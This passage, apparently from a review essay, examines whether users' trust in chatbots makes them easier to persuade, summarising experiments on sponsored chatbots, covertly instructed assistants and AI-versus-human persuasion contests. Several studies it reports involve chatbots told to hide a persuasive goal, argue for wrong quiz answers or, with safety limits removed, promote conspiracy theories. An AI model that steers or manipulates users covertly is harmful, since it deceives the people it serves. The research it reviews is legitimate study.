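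The rules are also still changing. In February, OpenAI said that it matched advertisements to the current topic, past chats and past interactions with advertisements. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by the end of August it was using the current conversation and not past chats. But *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that it had also begun to allow some advertisements for health and financial products, its fourth rule change since March. Battelle doubts that the original promises will last, and points out that OpenAI reserved the right to "build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers".

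One such way appeared in September, when OpenAI began testing the "Sponsored Agents" described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with a business-sponsored chatbot. This resembles the part of the book experiment that combined persuasion with a label, in which more than half of people chose a sponsored book. The resemblance is partial, because someone who clicks on an advertisement has chosen to hear from the seller and may be more on guard.

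### The comparison with salespeople

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* proposes that people think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople. Good salespeople listen, adapt to the customer and know their products, and customers trust them for it. Chatbots imitate this behaviour through fluent, attentive conversation. But the company that deploys a chatbot sets its goals, which may be to keep people talking, collect their data or sell them something. A user who trusts a chatbot because of how it talks therefore still doesn't know whether its goals match her own.

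The book experiment supports this last step. Using the same models and interface, one version described books neutrally and another promoted sponsored ones, and most people who used the persuasive version reported no bias. The paper's further claim, that companies' goals are rarely aligned with their users' well-being, has less support. A company that sells accountants a subscription to a bookkeeping chatbot benefits when the accounts are right, though one that earns commission on loans may benefit when the borrower pays too much.

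The comparison may also make chatbots sound easier to resist than they are. A customer in a car showroom knows that the salesperson wants to sell the car, but someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about cars may not suspect a sales motive. In that case, a better comparison might be a doctor whom a drug company secretly pays.

Defenders of commercial chatbots can reply that operators lose users if their advice is bad. Users can switch to a competitor in a minute, and a company with a billion users has a lot to lose. So even operators that care only about profit have a reason to look after users' interests, much as a local garage has a reason not to cheat customers who live nearby.

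The risk of losing users deters an operator from steering them only if users notice the steering. Suppose (the dollar amounts are invented) that an operator earns an extra $2 from each conversation in which it steers someone, and would lose $50 in future profit if that person left. Steering is profitable as long as fewer than 4% of people leave because of it. If 22.3% notice a bias, as in the book experiment, steering is profitable unless more than about 18% of those who notice leave (0.18 × 22.3% ≈ 4%). If the chatbot conceals its intent and only 14.6% notice, that threshold rises to about 27%, so concealment weakens the operator's reason to behave well.

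Users would also notice bad recommendations sooner for some products than for others. If a laptop the chatbot recommended overheats, its owner has a reason to stop taking the chatbot's advice. But a traveller who books a comfortable hotel on a chatbot's recommendation will probably never learn that a similar one across the street cost €30 less.

A chatbot can steer users without giving them bad advice. The book experiment drew its catalogue from lists of readers' favourite books of the past two decades, so people who took a sponsored title probably got a decent book. The threat of losing users protects people better against terrible recommendations than against slightly inferior ones, which can still be expensive. A borrower whose chatbot recommends a sound $200,000 mortgage at 0.2 percentage points above the best available rate would pay about $400 extra in the first year, and might still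 be satisfied enough to recommend the chatbot to friends.

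## Does trust make users easier to persuade?

A borrower who is happy with her mortgage will probably trust the chatbot more next time. The third premise of the common account is that such trust also makes people easier to persuade. Surveys seem to support this strongly, because people who trust a chatbot more also say they follow its advice more. Studies that follow people over time or change their beliefs about the chatbot provide weaker and more specific support.

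### A survey from the pandemic

In the first half of 2021, Brendel, Greve and colleagues surveyed 174 people who had just used a commercial chatbot to check whether they might have COVID (*Is it COVID or a Cold?*, 2022). The chatbot asked about their symptoms, which they mostly described by pressing buttons, and advised them whether to get a test or seek medical help. Users who felt more social presence trusted the chatbot more (standardised coefficient 0.489), and those who trusted it more had a stronger intention to follow its advice (0.424). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about 0.21 between social presence and intention to follow its advice.

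Brendel and colleagues conclude that designers should give such chatbots human-like features. Their survey only weakly supports this, because everyone used the same chatbot and answered all the questions at once. One of the three statements about trust was "I trust the decisions and suggestions of the chatbot", and agreeing with it is close to saying that one will follow them.

The survey also measured compliance, which is different from susceptibility. Suppose a man with a fever and a cough has already decided to get tested when the chatbot advises it. He may trust the chatbot and follow its advice, but it has not persuaded him. Many of the respondents seem to have been in his position. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.39 to the statement that the chatbot had confirmed their expectations, and only 3.07 to the statement that it made them reconsider their thinking about COVID-19.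 Respondents whose expectations were confirmed also trusted the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.49). To measure susceptibility, researchers have to know what people thought before the chatbot advised them.

### Three weeks of recipes and lemonade

Ischen and colleagues followed 242 people in the Netherlands for 15 weekdays. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. On days 5, 10 and 15, the recipe assistant recommended a drink from Belvoir, a real but little-known lemonade brand. On those days, participants rated their trust in the assistant, how much they liked the brand, and how likely they were to consider buying it.

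Ischen and colleagues used the three sets of ratings for a cross-lagged analysis, which tests whether one thing predicts a later change in another, and vice versa. Like Klein and Utz in their surveys of AI users, they compared each person's ratings with that person's own usual level. For example, a participant might usually rate his trust in the assistant 5 out of 7 and the lemonade 4 out of 7. After the assistant gives him several good recipes, his trust rises to 6 on day 10. If trust makes people easier to persuade, he should rate the lemonade above 4 on day 15.

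The researchers tested four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More conversations lead to more trust | Not supported |
| More trust leads to more conversations | Not supported |
| More trust leads to greater liking for the brand | Supported from day 10 to day 15 (coefficient 0.34), but not from day 5 to day 10 |
| More trust leads to a stronger intention to buy the brand | Not supported |

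On any single day, people who trusted the assistant more also liked the brand more (correlations of 0.37 to 0.53) and were more inclined to buy it (0.38 to 0.55). A one-off survey would therefore have shown a substantial link between trust and both kinds of persuasion. Most of that link disappeared when the researchers tracked changes within each person.

The one remaining link could be due to chance. If nothing had any effect, a single test would produce a result that strong about twice in a thousand times. But the two analyses (one for liking and one for buying) included 24 such tests, so the chance of at least one result that strong was roughly 5%. Ischen and colleagues suggest instead that trust takes a couple of weeks to affect attitudes, and longer to affect what people intend to buy.

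The study had little chance of detecting any effect of the number of conversations, because almost everyone completed nearly all of them. Participants earned a bonus for completing at least 80%. Average trust barely changed, from 4.76 on day 5 to 4.81 on day 15, while average liking for the brand, Belvoir, rose from 4.55 to 4.91. Growing trust therefore cannot explain the average rise in liking, which may reflect familiarity. Participants also rated two brands that the assistant never mentioned, but the published analysis covers only Belvoir, so it doesn't show whether liking rose for the other two as well.

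The assistant predates today's chatbots. It followed a script, took its recipes from a database and could not have answered a question about the lemonade's sugar content. In one respect, this simplicity should have favoured the hypothesis. According to the elaboration likelihood model, trust has the most influence when the message is something like a one-line plug for a soft drink. A modern chatbot can give arguments, which may persuade people even if they do not particularly trust it.

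### The flood-barrier budget

Yazan and colleagues used an assistant that did argue. They varied whether it was warm or neutral and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant. The tailored versions began by mentioning the person's job, studies or hobbies, then explained the flood barrier with analogies from that field. All four versions used the same pre-written arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. None told people to reject the budget, but each answer ended by encouraging them to re-evaluate it.

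The table shows how far participants' confidence in the experts fell, how many of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it, and how much participants trusted the assistant on seven-point scales:

| Assistant | Fall in confidence (out of 100) | Switched from approval to rejection | Competent trust | Emotional trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 | 60% | 5.09 | 4.60 |
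| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% | 4.80 | 4.44 |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 | 58% | 4.87 | 4.56 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% | 4.79 | 4.47 |

The plainest assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made the drop significantly smaller. Adding both made it only slightly smaller, and that difference could be due to chance. The share of people who switched hardly varied between the versions, and neither kind of trust differed significantly.

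Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the plain assistant's success but did not test them. It may have seemed cold but competent, and earlier research found that such sources persuade better than warm but incompetent ones when people want to make an accurate judgement. Emojis can make a writer seem less competent in formal settings. Tailoring may also have diluted the arguments, because it added about 21 words to each answer, and an analogy with gardening, for example, contains no information about a flood budget. Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because tailoring added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers without making them less persuasive. The researchers suggest that personal references suit a warm manner but seem out of place in a neutral one.

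None of these effects seems to have come through trust. Warmth was associated with a change of only −0.025 standard deviations in competent trust, so its indirect effect would have been tiny no matter how strongly trust affected persuasion. The lack of mediation is therefore evidence against the common account's second premise, that warmth raises trust, but has almost no bearing on the third.

The researchers suggest that warmth made no difference to trust because even the neutral assistants seemed fairly friendly. Participants rated the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.41 for the warm ones. Tailoring changed only how the assistant framed its arguments, so it may have given people little reason to think the assistant was more honest.

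The experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some people may have switched because the researchers asked them twice. That probably explains few of the switches, since only 11 of the 116 people who first rejected the budget later approved it, while more than half of those who first approved it later rejected it. But the experiment cannot show how much the chatbot contributed, because a leaflet with the same arguments might have worked just as well.

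It is also odd that so many decisions changed even though confidence in the experts fell by only 7 points on average, from 67 to 60. One possible explanation is that some people still thought well of the experts but decided that the budget would take too much from other services. The researchers would count these people as relying on the assistant but not as persuaded by it, even though its arguments may have changed their minds about the budget.

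### Why competent and emotional trust pointed in opposite directions

Participants with more competent trust in the assistant lost more confidence in the experts (standardised coefficient 0.196), while those with more emotional trust lost less (−0.200). On the original scales, each extra point of competent trust was associated with a drop in confidence about 3.5 points larger, and each extra point of emotional trust with a drop about 2.9 points smaller.

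These figures compare people who differ in one kind of trust but not the other. Such people are unusual, because the two kinds were closely correlated (about 0.77). Suppose Ben gives the assistant 5 for both kinds of trust and Ana gives it 6 for both. Under the model, Ana's confidence in the experts should fall by only about half a point more than Ben's, since the two effects almost cancel. If Chloe gives it 6 for competent trust and 4 for emotional trust, her confidence should fall by about 6.4 points more than Ben's. People tended to be persuaded more when they believed the assistant was honest but felt uneasy about depending on it, while trusting it more in both ways made almost no difference.

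Researchers who measured trust with a single score would probably have missed this pattern and might have concluded that trust was irrelevant. If we work back from the coefficients and ignore the other variables in the model, the correlation with persuasion would be about 0.04 for competent trust on its own and about −0.05 for emotional trust.

Yazan and colleagues interpret the result using the stereotype content model. Someone whose emotional trust exceeds their competent trust may see the assistant as warm but incompetent, and people are less likely to defer to such a source. This interpretation fits the negative coefficient, but the statements used to measure competent trust did not cover ability, so participants with low scores did not necessarily think the assistant was incompetent.

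Participants rated their trust last, so persuasion may also have produced the competent trust. A participant who had come to believe that the experts were exaggerating would naturally agree that the assistant gave unbiased information about the flood barrier. The negative coefficient is harder to explain this way, although people who had just changed their minds because of what a chatbot said may have felt a little uncomfortable about relying on it.

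The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The statistical evidence for each coefficient is modest (p = 0.030 for competent trust and 0.015 for emotional trust), and estimates for two such closely related measures tend to be unstable. The two kinds of trust also did not have opposite relationships with people's decisions. Higher competent trust went with more switching (0.209), about seven percentage points for each point on the scale. The coefficient for emotional trust was also positive (0.114), but too small to distinguish from zero.

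Komiak and Benbasat found that emotional trust mattered most when customers considered letting an agent choose for them. Participants in the flood experiment did not have that option, which may be one reason emotional trust had so little to do with what they decided.

### Tailored investment advice

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested tailoring arguments to people's own circumstances. Their 240 American participants, who had all invested in stocks before, ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an assistant, and then ranked them again. The assistant argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and it used the same evidence in every version. The researchers varied whether its writing style matched the participant's personality, and whether it connected its arguments to facts such as the participant's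 income, household and values.

Matching people's style had no reliable effect on their decisions, but connecting the arguments to their lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved rankings closer to the assistant's. Trust in the assistant's performance was almost the same with and without this tailoring (5.41 and 5.25 on a 0-to-7 scale), as was moral trust (5.05 and 4.98). Participants noticed the assistant's influence on them, rating it 5.20 out of 7 with the tailoring and 4.46 without.

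In the flood experiment, tailoring made a neutral assistant less persuasive. The kind of tailoring probably explains much of the difference from the stock experiment. A person's income and household affect how much risk they should take with an investment, so mentioning them can give that person another reason to prefer one company. But an analogy from someone's hobby gives them no reason to think a flood budget is too large. The stock experiment's result also depends on the measure. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved equally far towards the company the assistant promoted with and without tailoring.

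Participants who described themselves as advanced or expert investors rated the assistant higher on moral trust than less experienced investors did (5.46 vs. 4.75), but a smaller share of them changed their ranking (38.6% vs. 52.0%). The difference in ranking changes was not statistically significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. If the difference is real, it may be because experienced investors can believe an assistant is honest and still have their own reasons to disagree with it.

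A chatbot can influence people while their trust in AI falls. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that people trusted AI less after talking to a chatbot whose opinions clashed with its apparent political side, although such conversations may reduce polarisation.

These results show that a chatbot can become more influential without becoming more trusted, but trust may still affect persuasion. When a feature of the chatbot leaves trust unchanged, the experiment cannot show what a change in trust would have done. The same limitation applies to the flood experiment, which found no mediation by trust.

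### Lowering trust before the conversation

To test whether trust makes users easier to persuade, researchers have to change users' trust first. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came close to doing this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers then had ChatGPT argue against that belief in three rounds of conversation, with instructions to be persuasive but not to make up evidence.

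Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw no message. Another read a general warning that AI systems may be biased and are not definitive sources of truth. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The fourth read the third group's warning and facts about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman has supported both sides at different times, so the researchers could give Democrats and Republicans different messages without saying anything false.

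The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who read it, compared with 1.20 points among those who saw no message. The shorter party warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a message, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference.

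This experiment is better evidence for the third premise than any of the correlations, because it randomly assigned who received a reason to distrust ChatGPT and gave ChatGPT the same instructions for everyone. It is not conclusive, because reading that ChatGPT favours the other party may lower trust, but it may also remind people which side they are on and make them want to win the argument. The transcripts fit the second explanation at least as well. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, whereas distrust alone might have led them to dismiss ChatGPT or lose interest.

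General trust in AI also fell too little to explain the result. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by about 0.22 standard deviations but general trust by only 0.10. If the loss of general trust had caused the whole reduction, a change of one standard deviation in trust would have to shift opinion by more than two standard deviations, over ten times the coefficient for competent trust in the flood experiment. If trust was responsible, it was probably a narrower kind, such as trust in ChatGPT's impartiality about economics, which DiGiuseppe and Robison did not measure separately.

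Revealing the chatbot's motives had a larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an instruction to hide its persuasive goal.

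The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Reading the instructions gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot's goodwill and honesty. Those who read them rated the conversation as more manipulative, argued back more in their own minds, and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask about trust, and they measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they cannot show which reaction reduced persuasion.

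### What survives, and an experiment that would settle it

The evidence that trust generally makes users easier to persuade is weak. In the flood experiment, people who trusted the assistant more in both ways were hardly more persuaded, and in the lemonade study, trust predicted a later change in only one of four tests. There is better evidence that people are harder to persuade when they have a specific reason to think a chatbot is biased or has a hidden motive. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, such reasons concern the chatbot's integrity and benevolence more than its ability. There is weaker evidence that people who trust a chatbot's competence are more susceptible to persuasion, and no good evidence that feeling comfortable with a chatbot makes people more open to its arguments.

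Most of this evidence is about reducing trust. A warning can make people harder to persuade even if extra trust does not make them more compliant.

A decisive experiment would randomly vary competent and emotional trust before the persuasive attempt. Participants could first use the assistant for an unrelated task, such as planning a trip. A random half would get answers they could check and find correct, while the others would get some answers that turned out to be wrong. Separately, a random half would get a reassuring, attentive assistant, and the others a brisk one. The researchers would then measure both kinds of trust to confirm that each part of the session had changed the kind it was meant to.

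Next, the same assistant would give everyone the same arguments about a question on which they had already stated an opinion and made a decision with some money at stake. The arguments would be written in advance, because a chatbot that replies freely will say different things to people who argue with it. Another group would reconsider the question without hearing any arguments, to show how many people change their minds anyway. A quiz on the arguments, like the one Hovland and Weiss gave their students, would help check whether people who trusted the assistant had merely paid closer attention.

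If people who had seen the assistant answer correctly changed their views more than people who had seen it make mistakes, trust in its competence would probably be a cause of susceptibility to persuasion. If both groups changed their views equally, the third premise would fail for that kind of trust. Comparing the reassuring assistant with the brisk one in the same way would test emotional trust.

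The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the session changes trust by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of trust changes persuasion by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the coefficient in the flood experiment. The groups would differ in persuasion by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment would need about 3,100 people, not counting the group that hears no arguments, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 407 people, as in the flood experiment, the chance would be about one in six.

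## Persuasion that does not depend on trust

A chatbot could change people's minds even if their trust in it made no difference. It might supply more arguments than they can answer. If so, a chatbot that people have mixed feelings about should persuade nearly as well as one they admire. People might also argue less with a machine because it seems pointless, and a low opinion of the chatbot might then even help it persuade them. Or they might do what it asks because of how the conversation makes them feel, in which case they could trust it less and still comply.

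### Facts and figures

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. The researchers then measured participants' agreement with that position on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

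The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Focusing on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3 points. Some established techniques did worse than that, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging.

Tailoring the arguments to details such as each participant's age, party and reasons for their view added only 0.43 points on average. Tailoring had a larger effect on rankings in Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment, where the personal details were more relevant to the decision.

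Strategies that produced more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim, but those claims were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, though. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

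Trust is still part of the explanation for these results, because persuasion by facts needs some minimum of it. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that a rent freeze cut construction in some city by a third. He can't check the figure during the conversation, and it gives him a reason to oppose rent control only if he believes it. But if most people have that minimum of trust in a chatbot by default, extra trust may add little, which would fit the weak mediation by trust in other experiments.

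### Chatbots against expert persuaders

If the amount of information matters, a chatbot should have an advantage over people, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. They did not tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions on British policy issues, compared with a chat about something non-political:

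| Persuader | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

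The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slower AI was less persuasive, even though it seemed more human by 7.5 points out of 100, which should have helped it under the common account. Participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, each by 6 or 7 points, so the loss of information may not fully explain the drop in persuasion.

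The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

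Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, perceived knowledge and trust could be part of the explanation after all.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. Attitudes based on surface cues should fade sooner, so this is weak evidence that the AI did not rely mainly on such cues.

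The AI's advantage extended to donations. Participants in the fourth experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. But participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which may have contributed to the larger donations. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

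### Paid persuaders and confident words

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that suggested a different reason for the chatbots' advantage. The researchers paid people for accuracy on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Most quiz takers chatted with a partner, either a person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human partners earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful.

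Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The gap was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7%, compared with 35.4%). On those questions, people paired with Claude got 55.1% right, while people who took the quiz alone averaged 70.2%.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the researchers' mediation analysis, these certainty words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage of nearly 8. The amount of text may have accounted for about 5 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

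Later evidence suggests that the amount of information explains the AI's persuasiveness better than confident wording does. In a follow-up quiz, DeepSeek v3 used words of certainty even more often than Claude did, but had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than they did and still won.

Claude's advantage was about 13 points on the first question of the quiz and shrank by roughly one point per question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People may start by giving a chatbot the benefit of the doubt, then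 stop when they catch it misleading them.

### Arguing back less

Quantity cannot explain why the same replies would persuade better when people think a machine wrote them. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino describes experiments conducted with S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

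People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its code. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind, so they defended their own view less and became more open to the opposing one.

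If this explanation is right, a chatbot that seems more human might be less persuasive, contrary to part of the common account, because users would think it worth arguing with. A chatbot could also influence people who think little of it. For example, a woman who regards her chatbot as just autocomplete may not bother to tell it why she prefers to run in the evening. She then never reminds herself of her reasons, and could be easier to persuade to change.

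Warnings about a chatbot's bias may have the opposite effect, since the strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people argue back more. However, trust could also affect how much people argue, since people are unlikely to spend long disputing a source they consider reliable. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary how open to persuasion a chatbot seems while keeping its apparent reliability the same. Also, few people have strong views to defend about exercise times, and Tomaino's summary gives no effect sizes.

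### The conspiracy dialogues

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the study that did most to start this field, tested persuasion on beliefs that people defend strongly. In it, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their belief with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later, though The Decoder reports that average belief remained above 60%.

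According to MIT Sloan, the researchers reasoned that believers in the same theory often have different arguments for it, so a debunker needs to know a great deal and tailor each reply. A chatbot can tailor its replies to a person's arguments without knowing anything about them in advance, because people give their reasons as they talk. That may be why adding a profile of the user made so little difference in the political experiments.

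Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also worked when people thought the AI was human. This suggests that participants who knew they were talking to an AI did not believe it only because machines seem neutral. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which labelled the chatbot as an AI for some participants and as a human for others, concludes that such chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. This seems to conflict with Tomaino's result. The AI label may make people argue less on trivial subjects but make them suspicious on subjects like vaccines.

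The 20% fall is an average, so people who already trusted AI may have changed their beliefs by a different amount from people who did not. A later experiment gives indirect evidence about trust. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safety restrictions removed, the model was as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Yet people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it, which suggests that their trust was partly a result of the conversation.

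Distrust does seem to have mattered to some of the original participants. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on a rereading of the 2024 transcripts to see why some people resisted. Some treated the chatbot like a naive or gullible person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues call this "negative anthropomorphism".

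These users did not accuse the chatbot of lying. They seem to have thought that it meant well but that it believed whatever official sources said, which in Mayer and colleagues' terms is a doubt about its ability rather than its benevolence. A chatbot can therefore seem human in a way that makes it less persuasive. But the transcripts cannot show that this doubt caused the resistance. Someone determined to keep believing that the moon landings were faked could use the chatbot's supposed naivety as a reason to dismiss the evidence.

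### A gloomy chatbot asks for money

The clearest case of trust and compliance apparently moving in opposite directions comes from *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), a study of charitable giving. In it, 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom talked for three minutes to a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The researchers made eight versions of the chatbot by varying whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate.

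Participants trusted the pessimistic versions less than the optimistic ones, by 0.22 points, and thought them less competent, by 0.37 points. Talking to them also made people feel worse. Yet people tended to donate more when the chatbot was pessimistic, though the difference was very small and borderline significant (p = 0.05), and donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions overall. The result does not establish that pessimism increases donations, although the paper discusses it as a potential tool for manipulation.

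Participants still gave about €0.97 more for each extra point of trust and €0.92 more for each extra point of perceived competence. If these links were causal, the pessimistic versions' lower ratings should have reduced donations by about 0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 = €0.55 per person. Donations did not fall, so something else may have offset the lower ratings.

Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave in order to feel better (negative-state relief), but they did not test this. Their data give the idea little support, because people who felt better gave more. But participants rated their mood and trust after deciding on their donation, so generous people may have felt better because they gave, or decided that a chatbot they had just given money to must be trustworthy. The researchers also note that in an earlier experiment, people were more generous after interacting with an optimistic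 chatbot.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nearly all of these experiments put people into conversations designed to change their minds. With an everyday assistant, opportunities to persuade would have to arise in conversations that people start for other reasons. The assistant may have an advantage, though, if months of useful answers have made its user less wary.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and paid people to use it for four weeks before trying to persuade anyone. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

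For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult. It was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a discussion of jobs or taxes. Other participants used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

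Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. The covert arguments shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity only partly explains the weak effect. Among people whom the instructions exposed to the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded.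 Covert mentions were also short, with a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 for the argument in the open conversation, which fits the evidence that the amount of information matters.

Prior trust may have made the covert argument slightly more persuasive. The argument moved people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), but the study cannot rule out a meaningful difference, since the p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations either way.

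### Whether a familiar assistant can steer its users unnoticed

The results of Velez and colleagues should reduce the fear that a company could change its users' politics with a line of hidden instructions. Users choose most of the topics, and few choose politics. The paper cites Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude, which show that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations in the last week of September 2026. A chatbot that raised politics more often would be easier to detect.

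Some users noticed bias even in the restrained version. Its users rated it 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This small average difference in ratings would arise if about one user in eight raised their rating by a point and everyone else noticed nothing. The two groups trusted their chatbots about equally, so those who sensed a bias did not clearly withdraw their trust.

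Comparing 1 point with 21 probably overstates how much weaker covert persuasion is. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after the last covert mention. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert mention within the previous 24 hours. The open conversation's effect would presumably have faded too, but the researchers did not measure it again.

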